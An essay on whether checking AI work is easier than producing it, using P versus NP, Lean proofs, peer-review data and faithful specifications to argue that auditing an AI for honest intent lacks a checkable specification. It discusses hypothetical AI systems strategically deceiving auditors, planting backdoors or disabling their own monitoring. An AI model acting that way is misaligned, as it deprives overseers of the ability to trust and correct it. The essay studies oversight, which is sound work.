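# Why arguments that verification is easier than generation presuppose a checkable specification

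## The claim that checking is easier than producing, and the mathematics behind it

"Verification is easier than generation" is a working assumption in much research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. It means that judging whether a piece of work is good takes less skill or effort than doing the work. For example, filling in a sudoku grid may take an hour, while checking a filled grid takes a minute. Safety researchers rely on this assumption because they expect AI systems to produce work that people could not have produced themselves, and people or other AI systems will have to judge whether that work is good.

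The *generator* is the person or system that produces an answer. A *checker* is a procedure that takes a task and a proposed answer and accepts or rejects the answer. A *specification* is a statement of what counts as a correct answer, and a formal specification is exact enough for a machine to apply. An *auditor* is a person or system that tries to find out whether a generator is being deceptive. Sudoku has a formal specification (each digit once in every row, column and box), so a beginning programmer can write a checker for it. Nobody has written a checker for "this system is honest", and most of the problems with the argument come from that.

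### The claim as its advocates put it

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made one of the most influential versions of the claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). It was one of his five reasons for optimism about a plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to act as people intend, while people evaluate the results with AI help. Leike argued that if evaluation is easier than generation, humans with this help "have an advantage over similarly smart AI generators", so their judgments can be used to train AI systems on harder tasks. He did not expect this to work for arbitrarily hard tasks, but thought it only had to work far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

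Leike's sentence is conditional, and he supported its condition, that checking is easier than producing, with examples from many domains, including smartphone reviews and spectator sports. He began with formal problems. He wrote that most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, the claim is mathematically true for a large class of problems.

Leike also named exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. Inputs that an adversary has constructed may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. In his example, which is close to the auditor's case, someone who controls only the source of randomness during training can plant a backdoor in the model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will miss the flaw in the training code.

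Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, made the broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, had argued that humans could not verify what AI systems proposed, including contributions to alignment research. Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that it fits badly with practical experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

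Christiano's generalisation is based on experience, not complexity theory. It comes from a list of disagreements that he described as mostly stated without argument, and he added that this point was not part of his central hopes for alignment. Mathematics can help support Leike's first example, but it can do very little to support Christiano's claim, which has to be judged by what engineers and scientists find when they check each other's work.

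The claim matters to a dispute about whether competition among AI agents favours deceivers or auditors. Suppose one agent reports on its work and a second agent of equal ability audits the report. If checking is easier, the auditor should win and keep winning as both improve. If deceiving is easier in that setting, each general gain in ability may help the deceiver more. People who expect auditors to win often cite NP problems and formal proofs as cases where checking is undoubtedly easier. How much we can infer about auditing from those cases depends on what they consist of.

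### P, NP and the checker

Complexity theorists measure a method by how its running time grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if, even on the worst input of length n, it finishes within a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. **P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (Wigderson, 2009), a survey for non-specialists, gives the example of finding a short route between two cities on a map. Listing every route on a map of 100 cities would take longer than the age of the universe, but a well-designed algorithm can handle a million cities.

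**NP** takes one more ingredient, a relation R(x, w). Here x is the question, for instance a particular formula or map, and w is a *certificate*: extra information, such as a solution or a proof, that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly. A problem belongs to NP if there is a relation R with these properties:

- the certificate w is short, at most polynomially longer than x;
- a checker computes R(x, w), true or false, in time polynomial in the length of x;
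- the right answer to x is yes exactly when at least one w makes R(x, w) true.

The third property matters to an auditor because it means that if the right answer is no, no certificate passes, whoever wrote it. The checker can take w from a liar, a lucky guess or a machine nobody understands and still reject a false yes. The definition provides no certificates for "no" answers. Problems whose "no" answers have certificates that can be checked quickly form a separate class, co-NP.

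Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore w and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with a quick check also has a quick solution.

The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT. The input is a formula built from variables that can each be true (1) or false (0), and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Take

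(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Someone proposes the certificate a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The checker goes through the clauses one at a time:

| Clause | Values under the proposed assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 1 or 0 | true |
| not a or c | 0 or 1 | true |
| not b or not c | 1 or 0 | true |

All three clauses are true, so the formula has a solution. If the proposed assignment had been a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, the third clause would have been false and the checker would have rejected it. That rejection would have ruled out only that one assignment, without showing that the formula has no solution.

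With three variables there are only eight assignments, and finding a solution is no harder than checking one. The difference appears in larger formulas. For a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses of three terms each, checking one assignment means looking up at most 600 values. A naive search, which tries assignments until one works, may have to go through all 2^50 of them, about 1.1 million billion. A machine that tests a billion assignments a second would need 13 days. With ten more variables it would need more than 36 years, while checking one assignment would take hardly any longer.

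Each clause in the small formula has two terms, and formulas of that kind are easy to solve at any size. If a = 1, the second clause forces c = 1, and the third then forces b = 0. An algorithm that follows such chains can decide in polynomial time whether the formula can be satisfied. When clauses have three terms, fixing one value usually leaves two ways to satisfy a clause, so the next value isn't forced, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method. The same procedure quickly checks a proposed solution to either kind of formula, so a quick check does not by itself make a problem hard to solve.

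Satisfiability with at most three terms per clause, or 3-SAT, is *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Thousands of other problems share this property. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in which your employer asks you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. You could check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but no known method for finding such a list is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

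In each of these examples, someone gives the checker a certificate. Without it, the checker faces the original problem with no advantage over anyone else. In another of his exceptions, Leike noted that it is very difficult to tell whether some binary data is a hashed picture of a dog (a hash is a scrambled fingerprint that is easy to compute and hard to reverse). But if the person who made the hash supplies the picture, anyone can hash it again and compare. An honest generator with a good answer has strong reason to supply a certificate, but a deceiver has no reason to supply one showing that it is deceiving.

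### Proofs as certificates

Formal proof is the other common example. Let x be a mathematical statement together with a limit on length, and let w be a proposed proof within that limit, written in a formal language. The checker tests whether each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. R(x, w) is true if every line passes and the last line is the statement.

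The limit on proof length is necessary because without it a theorem might have only proofs too long to read in polynomial time, and the problem would fall outside NP. If P = NP, one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long, as Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Complexity theorists used to joke that whoever proved P = NP would win all seven of the million-dollar Millennium Prizes, by using that result to solve the other six problems.

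Wigderson illustrates the gap with Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians needed more than three centuries to find a proof, but they verified Andrew Wiles's proof, which was about 200 pages long, in a couple of years. Wigderson guessed that a fully formal version might run to 20,000 pages, which a simple program would check in a second. In September 2026, NDTV reported, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had completed a formal version in 11 days, working largely on its own. That version was longer than Wigderson had guessed, at 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

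Proof checking is also where checking an untrusted generator has come closest to ordinary practice. AI companies now publish proofs of famous conjectures that their models found, with Lean files attached. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that such files certify correctness to a level well beyond what a journal would normally demand. He does not have to ask whether the model that wrote the proof is honest or what it was trying to achieve, because Lean checks whether each step follows.

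Lean certifies only the formal statement in the file. Somebody has to read both that statement and the accompanying paper to determine whether it matches the paper's claim.

### What P ≠ NP would establish

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can't be solved in polynomial time, including 3-SAT and every other NP-complete problem. This would give Leike's formal example a proven basis, but the theorem would still be narrower than the claims people want to support with it.

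A proof that P ≠ NP would concern worst cases. An algorithm that is slow on some formulas, however rare, does not solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, even if it is fast on every formula that anyone wants solved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow allows that P might equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, or that P ≠ NP might hold while solvers work well on the problems people care about. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical inputs, and P ≠ NP alone would not guarantee that any exist.

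A proof that P ≠ NP would also concern families of questions with no limit on size, and would imply nothing about a single question. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an example from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and computation equivalent to about 85 years on one machine, to prove that no shorter tour exists. The yes-or-no form of the problem is NP-complete, yet they solved this enormous instance. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular system is deceiving its operators also faces a single instance. Wigderson answers that many single tasks belong naturally to a family, as proving Fermat's theorem belongs to proving theorems, so the general theory bears on them. That is fair,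 but somebody still has to specify which family the auditor's question belongs to.

More important for auditing, the theorem would not apply to any task that has no relation R. By definition, NP contains only problems with an efficient check. Leike was right that the class is large, but its size is no evidence that a task outside it, or one for which nobody has yet specified a relation R, will be easy to check.

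A formal specification isn't enough unless there is also a way to check answers against it. The question "Will this program run forever?" is precise, but it follows from work going back to Alan Turing in the 1930s that no checker, however slow, can confirm every correct "yes" answer from a finite certificate without also accepting some incorrect ones.

Wigderson is more hopeful about how far the class reaches. He argues that people seldom take on a serious question unless they expect to recognise an answer, and that when recognition remains informal, it is often because nobody has had a motive to formalise it. He points to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Fewer than one collision in a million carries new information, and the detectors produce far more data than anyone can store, so physicists had to define which data were worth a look exactly enough for programs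 to decide at once what to keep.

This is good evidence that formal specifications are not confined to mathematics. It gives less support for checking honesty this way, because the physicists had a theory of what ordinary collisions look like, and protons do not adjust their behaviour to get past the filter. Wigderson says that tasks from science and engineering fall into NP only after somebody has suitably formalised the recognition process, and that formalisation is most of an AI auditor's job.

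The auditor's safety does not depend on P ≠ NP, though the argument often appeals to it. That open conjecture is about how hard it is to generate solutions. The auditor wants a fast checker that no generator can fool, and the relation R, which every NP problem has by definition, is such a checker. If P = NP, finding solutions becomes easy too, but false ones still fail the check.

### Where the mathematics stands at the end of 2026

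P versus NP is still open, but in the autumn of 2026 AI systems settled two related questions that had been unsolved for decades. The two results suggest different conclusions.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a claim about the difficulty of solving 3-SAT that is stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. If it is true, algorithms can improve on trying all 2^n assignments only by shrinking the constant in the exponent. Hundreds of papers have used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard.

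It is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had found a faster algorithm. According to the technology site Enter.co, the model reached the proof on 16 October and OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. Anthropic then released its own paper with the same conclusion, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

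Fortnow sets out the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For clauses of any fixed width, the algorithm decides whether a formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in time that grows roughly as

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, and the hypothesis fails.

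This fraction shrinks very slowly. If, for illustration, C is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the fraction is at least 1 for every n from 16 to 65,536, so the formula gives no improvement over trying all 2^n assignments. The exponent drops to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, a number with 78 digits. The true constant may differ, but this slow decline makes it easy to see why Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

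The gain also does not carry over to NP as a whole. *Computational Complexity* explains that translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps.

The refutation means that 3-SAT is easier to solve, for large enough formulas, than most researchers had assumed, while checking a proposed solution is as easy as before. The gap between the two has therefore narrowed in the textbook example of a problem that is easy to check and hard to solve. Any argument that depends on the *size* of the gap relies on what people have so far failed to find, and AI systems are now making some of these discoveries. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reported that Impagliazzo reacted with unease. He would have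 preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, and he worried that people might be left mainly verifying what AI systems discover.

The second result supports the belief that P ≠ NP. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of the question that permits only addition and multiplication. The class VP contains the families of polynomials of moderate degree that can be computed with polynomially many such operations. The class VNP contains the families obtained by taking a polynomial g(x, e) from VP and summing its values over every string e of zeros and ones of a given, polynomial length. The string e is like the certificate w, but an NP problem is to decide whether at least one w passes the check, while computing a polynomial in VNP means finding a total over all the strings.

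The test case is the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. It is computed by choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products over all possible choices. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, this gives ad + bc. The *determinant* is the same sum with minus signs on half of the terms, which gives ad − bc for this table. Cancellation among the terms makes the determinant quick to compute even for large tables. Valiant conjectured that there is no similarly fast way to compute the permanent, and that VP and VNP therefore differ.

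On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, checked in Lean, and OpenAI released another proof later the same day. Fortnow reports in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least 2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c > 0. Aaronson reports a slightly weaker bound from OpenAI, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

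Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial, which is all the conjecture required, but not by much. With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, Anthropic's expression is about 3 million for a table with 1,024 rows, only three times the square of 1,024. The best known method takes about 2^n operations. A proof that P ≠ NP might likewise establish only a small gap between checking and producing.

VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP. Fortnow explains that circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so a task can be infeasible for the circuits but feasible for a computer. He calls the result a major step towards proving that computations are hard, but thinks it provides no technique for handling the full power of computation. He does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by human or machine.

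Aaronson reads the same events differently. His confidence that P ≠ NP dropped from 97 to 95 per cent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96 after VP ≠ VNP. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off. The two men disagree about when a proof will come, but they largely agree on which answer it will establish. Fortnow has observed that, apart from code-breaking, he is running out of real-world problems that would still require P = NP.

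## Writing the task down as a question, an answer and a check

People often cite NP problems as evidence about tasks that look nothing like them. One way to test the comparison is to write the new task in the form that every NP problem has. That form has four blanks:

- the instance x, which is the particular question;
- the proposed answer w, with any certificate that comes with it;
- the relation R(x, w), which is true exactly when the answer is right;
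- the cost of computing R.

If you can fill in all four and checking takes little computation, the task is like satisfiability and the argument from NP may carry over. You can't make that argument without writing down the relation, because you can't say how much computation it takes to check a relation you haven't specified.

Here are three tasks in this form. The first is the small satisfiability problem already worked through. The second is choosing the best refrigerator by one's own long-term values, an example that John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024). The third is determining whether an AI system wrote an audit report with *honest intent*, which means without trying to make anyone believe something it thinks is false.

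| Blank | Satisfiability | Refrigerator | Audit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c) | Forty models on sale, with prices and data sheets | The report, with the logs of the system's work |
| Proposed answer | a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | "Model 17 is the best one for me" | "The system wrote this with honest intent" |
| Relation | Every clause contains a true term | Empty: "best by my long-term values" is a phrase, and nobody can compute it | Empty: the definition of honest intent is a sentence, and nobody can compute it |
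| Cost | At most six look-ups | Cannot be stated | Cannot be stated |

Wentworth had no idea how to write down a Boolean circuit (a network of and, or and not gates) that some input satisfies if and only if a particular refrigerator is the best one for him. He added that even a circuit containing a quantum-level simulation of him would not help, because both the values he states and the preferences his choices reveal differ from his long-term values.

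An auditor of an AI system is sometimes in nearly the position Wentworth imagined. A company that owns a model has an exact copy of it and can run it as often as it likes. But it has no procedure that takes the copy and the report and computes whether the system was aiming to mislead.

Other examples from Wentworth fail for a different reason, which is that the instance leaves out the evidence needed to check the answer. He imagines a product built by 100 workers that works only if each does his part correctly. It fails at launch, and the worker who made the backup connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether he did his job. He also imagines reading a biology paper that reports which protein controls inflammation after a type of skull surgery. A program could look for clumsily invented data or suspicious statistics, but a single paper doesn't hold enough information to establish that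 its result is right. In both cases we can say fairly well what "right" means, and more tests or a repeat of the experiment could supply the missing evidence. By contrast, more data about refrigerators would not tell Wentworth what his long-term values are.

### The program that halts

Wentworth had made the underlying argument in 2022. He wrote that people who think a lot about P versus NP often come away with the intuition that verification is easier than generation. But they get this intuition from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. They can therefore conclude only that verification is easier than generation *among problems for which verification is easy*, which he thought was a much less impressive claim.

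He illustrated it with the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Producing such a program is easier than checking one. A program that prints "hello" and stops is enough. But the checker has to work on a program that someone else has written, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. For instance, the program might search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stop when it finds one. To know whether it halts, you would have to know whether those axioms are consistent.

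Critics pointed out that this compares unlike tasks, since the generator writes one program of its own choosing while the checker has to handle any program. People who sided with Wentworth thought the mismatch was realistic, since you can stay within what you understand when you write something, but have to deal with whatever other people send when you check their work.

Paul Christiano replied that the checker can reject an answer that is too hard to check. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, which anyone can do by making a 12-inch pile. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the checker would need very precise instruments, and some philosophical clarity about the meaning of "tall", to decide whether it passes. But the checker can ask for a taller pile. A checker who asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for contradictions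 in arithmetic can likewise reject it.

In effect, Christiano replaces the relation with a stricter one. For example, "this program halts" might become "this program has no loops and never calls itself". A checker can confirm this by reading the code once, and every program that meets this condition halts. The customer rejects many programs that halt, but this matters little if the generator can easily write another.

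The replacement works because somebody knows that the stricter property guarantees the original one. Nobody has found a visible feature of a report that guarantees honest intent. An auditor could send back every report that looks evasive, but a competent deceiver would write one that looks straightforward. Wentworth similarly argued that an adversary looks for cases that fool both the checker and the person who decides which cases are borderline. Christiano expected that someone else could then point out the trick, which is a separate argument about catching individual lies.

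Others objected that Wentworth's generator never had to support its claim. A checker can require a proof with each program and reject any pair whose proof is too hard to follow. For example, you can easily make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. If you have only the product, the only known general way to confirm that it has two prime factors is to factor it, which is infeasible by published methods for numbers of many hundreds of digits. But if you are given the factors too, such as 89 and 97 for 8,633, you can confirm it with one multiplication and two primality tests.

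A general argument supports this objection. If the solver and the checker are given the same yes-or-no question, and we can choose what counts as a certificate, checking never has to take more computation than answering, because the checker can ignore the certificate and answer the question directly.

I think these objections defeat the halting program as a counterexample to the usual belief about P and NP.

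These repairs do less to weaken Wentworth's argument about NP, because each starts from a relation that somebody has already written down. He considered a version of the refrigerator problem in which an AI system gives him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is the best by his own values. Each step might be valid, but the proof would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are correct.

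### Problems that are hard and tasks that nobody has formalised

Wentworth summed up his examples by saying that most real-world problems are outside NP. A problem can be outside NP because checking its answers takes too much computation, or because nobody has stated it as a computational problem. Participants in the debate often treat these reasons as the same, although they need different remedies.

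Counting the solutions of a formula is a computational problem whose answer can be hard to check. The formula in the table has exactly two solutions: a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and a = 0, b = 1, c = 0. If someone claims that the count is two and lists both, a checker can quickly confirm that each one works, which shows that there are at least two. To show that there is no third, the checker must rule out the other six assignments. A large formula has far too many assignments to rule out one by one, and nobody knows of a short certificate that would rule them out in general. Complexity theorists therefore believe that the question "does this formula have exactly k solutions?" lies outside NP.

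Even so, all four blanks are filled in. The instance is the formula, the answer is a number, and the relation is true if that number equals the count. Anyone can describe a method that would check the number given enough time, such as trying every assignment and keeping a tally. Faster machines and better algorithms both reduce the time needed.

Nobody can describe even a hopelessly slow method for choosing the best refrigerator. One commenter on Wentworth's post observed that if he could write down a quickly computable function to score each model, the problem would be in P, because he could score all forty and take the highest. A faster computer won't help him until he has that function. The audit report lacks such a function too, so AI systems could go on settling famous questions in complexity theory without bringing the auditor any closer to a check for honesty.

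A correct relation exists for any finite set of answers, because there is always a table of right verdicts. If one of the forty refrigerators really is the best, then one of forty possible tables, each with a single "yes", is correct, and a program could look up its verdicts almost instantly. For 1,000 audit reports there are 2^1000 possible tables of "honest" and "dishonest", and if each report has a true verdict, exactly one table is entirely correct. But the auditor has no way to write that table, or to recognise it if somebody else produced it.

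Jason Wei, an AI researcher who has done much to popularise the claim that checking is easier, observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that an answer key makes it trivial to check a solution to a competition problem in mathematics, and that good test cases do much the same for code. But somebody who could already tell right answers from wrong ones had to prepare the key. Wei argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI systems on it, and the first of his five conditions for verifiability is that everyone agrees what good solutions are. His version of the claim therefore requires agreement about the check at the outset.

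### Recognising good work without a specification

The best reply is that people judge work every day without a formal specification, so an empty third blank doesn't make judgment impossible. You can tell that a chair is comfortable or that a bottle doesn't leak without being able to make either. Christiano gave several examples from fields he knew. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and it is much easier to confirm that general relativity explains the known observations than to invent it.

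Jan Leike made the same case with everyday examples in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones, even on vague qualities such as how nice they are to hold, far more easily than they could build a better one. Employers put much less effort into evaluating an employee than the employee puts into the job. If these evaluations carried no information, Leike argued, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped evaluations should be outcompeting those that didn't.

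These examples are good evidence that informal judgment often works, but they differ in how much of the judging is informal. A football match has a scoreboard and written rules, so the third blank, the check, is close to filled in. Many of the judgments also depend on trying out what is being judged. Christiano's claim about software assumed that the reviewer could interact with the program and get clear explanations and good tests from its author. Leike left open how much easier evaluation is without such feedback. He wrote that if reviewers dare not run code because it may contain a trojan, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

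Informal judgment can also fail without an adversary. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error.

#### What the NeurIPS experiment measured

Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet he reported that review committees agree 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94 per cent of the time on which papers deserve an oral or "spotlight" presentation. He called this an incredibly high rate, given how much less effort goes into reviewing a paper than writing it.

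The figures come from an experiment at the 2021 conference, which its organisers describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees, without telling the committees. The two disagreed about 203 papers, or 23 per cent, and agreed about the other 77 per cent. Because each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have matched about 65 per cent of the time. The committees agreed clearly more often than that, which Leike's argument depends on, but one committee rejected 50.6 per cent of the papers that the other accepted.

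The 94 per cent figure is much weaker evidence. Across all the pairs, one set of committees chose 29 papers for oral or spotlight presentation and the other chose 25, but they shared only three choices. Random selection at the same rates would have produced about one shared choice, but it would also have produced about 94 per cent agreement, because both committees in a pair leave out nearly every paper.

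Some of the disagreement was mild. The disagreement rate fell from 23 to 16 per cent when the organisers counted borderline decisions as consistent, and senior reviewers said in 48 per cent of their responses that the paper could have gone either way. But in other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR, a similar conference, would have disagreed on a comparable share of papers, 20 to 25 per cent, between 2017 and 2025. When Huang tested this method against the NeurIPS experiment, it tended to overstate how consistent committees are.

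Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. An auditor needs to find a fault that somebody has hidden, and the evidence that reviewers can do this is less encouraging. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that had been inserted on purpose. The language model GPT-4 could identify certain flaws, so AI may help. This is a single experiment, and the result must depend on how subtle the flaw was, but it is closer to the auditor's task than any rate of agreement. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can be much more consistent than human ones, although models from different families sometimes agreed less than a random baseline. Models with similar training may agree because they overlook the same things.

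Leike limited his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The check for that task is whether the committee accepts the paper, and a committee can hardly be wrong about whether it accepted a paper. The equivalent check for an audit would be whether the auditor accepts the report, and a deceiver can pass that check by fooling the auditor.

Wentworth and Christiano argued in 2022 about how accurate reviewing has to be. Wentworth said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost no one would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if including an error carried a death sentence, no one would be competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was exactly what people need to delegate work to AI systems. Whether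 he is right depends on how much harm a missed deception does. A company can absorb some padded expense claims, but if it fails to notice a system disabling its own monitoring, it may not be able to correct the mistake later.

#### Which tasks people delegate

Leike's examples are also activities that people chose partly because they are easy to judge. He says himself that a sport wouldn't be worth watching if spectators couldn't follow it. Customers prefer to buy things they can compare, and employers prefer to hire for work they can assess. Wentworth argued that this selection is general, since problems with easily checked solutions are the easiest to outsource and so the most likely to be profitable. A list of successful delegations will therefore make checking look easier than it is for tasks in general.

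Leike also gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and are sometimes contaminated. Finding this out takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can't reliably tell which products are good, and poor ones often flood the market. People value his other exceptions, signatures and encrypted images, because outsiders find them hard to check or reverse. Wei adds ordinary cases in which checking takes longer than proposing. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to establish whether it benefits the general population.

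Lists of failures suffer from selection too. Wentworth expects that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. He admits that testing this would take a lot of work. He also argues that we should expect to miss many hard-to-check flaws, so seldom seeing them is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that we can look at fields where the truth comes out later, such as software security, and measure whether flaws take one, ten or a hundred hours to notice. Such measurements would be better evidence than either man's list.

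A laboratory could benefit from giving AI systems only the work that its staff can judge well and keeping the rest. But it has to ask whether a system is deceiving it, however hard that is to check, because of the consequences if the answer is yes.

### "Easier" and "easy"

In the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post, a critic accused him of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to verify to the much stronger claim that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that one hard-to-verify property was enough for his argument. If people must be sure of some property of a system in order to survive it, and that property is hard to verify, then they can't safely outsource aligning the system, however many other properties they can check. His candidates were strategic deception, whether the system builds another AI, and whether the system's notions of "human" and "dead" extend to new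 situations the way ours do. The critic answered that strategic deception covers many features, and that people can check some of them for evidence of whether a system is dangerous.

Another critic thought Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to Christiano the belief that verification is generally "easy", but the slogan is only that verification is *easier* than generation. Hidden defects in a refrigerator count against the slogan only if building a better refrigerator would take less work than noticing them. Christiano did not reply to the post, but other researchers who defended the slogan also said the post misdescribed his views.

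The critic is right about the wording, and many decisions do depend on the comparison. Someone who can judge alignment research with a tenth of the effort of doing it gains a great deal by delegating it, even if the judging is hard and imperfect. But deciding whether to trust a system that may be deceiving its operators also depends on an absolute quantity, the chance that a deception gets past the checks they have the resources to run. Even if checking takes a hundredth of the effort of deceiving, it could still miss an important deception.

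## Testing whether a formal specification says what was meant

A specification can fail to say what was meant even when all four blanks are filled in and the check is easy to run. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, writes a formal specification of sorting, and gets a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. Few cases are more favourable to the claim that checking is easier than producing. Yet *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would be useless, but a correct proof could show that it meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

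A *faithful specification* is a formal specification that accepts exactly the answers its author meant to accept. An unfaithful one may accept wrong answers, so that a machine certifies a program that doesn't work. It may also reject right answers, so that a good program fails the check.

The sorting specification can be repaired, but the first repair that comes to mind may not be enough. Take the list 3, 1, 3, whose sorted version is 1, 3, 3:

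| Specification | Empty list | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing order, repeats allowed | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Also: same length as the input, and the same values occur | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Increasing order, repeats allowed, and each value occurs as often as in the input | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Strictly increasing order, and each value occurs as often as in the input | rejects | rejects | rejects |

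The second specification lets a program replace one of the 3s with a second 1, even though it sounds like a description of sorting. The third is right for numbers. The fourth differs from the third by one word, and no output can satisfy it for this list because 3 occurs twice.

Even the third specification can allow different results if the items are more than numbers. When a shop sorts its customer records by surname, for example, the specification allows two customers called Smith to stay in their original order or swap places. Whether allowing both is a fault depends on what the shop wanted, which nobody can find out by studying the formal text.

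### An old dispute about proved programs

Computer scientists were already arguing about this gap in the 1970s. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that a proof is a message. A mathematician tries it out on colleagues, writes it up and sends it to referees. If readers like it, they put it in their own words, generalise it, use it in their own work and connect it with other fields. Mathematicians treat the theorem as established only after much of this has happened.

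In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could discredit the other's. The evidence favored the Americans only after a third group produced another proof that supported their result.

De Millo and his co-authors thought formal proofs about programs could never earn belief in this way, because nobody would read 20,000 lines of routine deductions. They also thought fully automatic verification was impossible, and predicted that a machine would never return "verified" for a real program of any size. This part of their case now looks wrong, given the 13 million lines of Lean behind Fermat's Last Theorem. The paper had critics at the time, including the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made excellent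 observations but drew some wrong conclusions. In his view, it contrasted a sensible engineering approach with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters defended.

Two of their objections do not depend on the length of proofs, and both still stand. The first is that a program is formal but the requirement for it is informal, so the step from requirement to program "must necessarily be informal". They opened the paper with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's challenge to anyone who offers a precise definition meant to match his vague feeling for correctness: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

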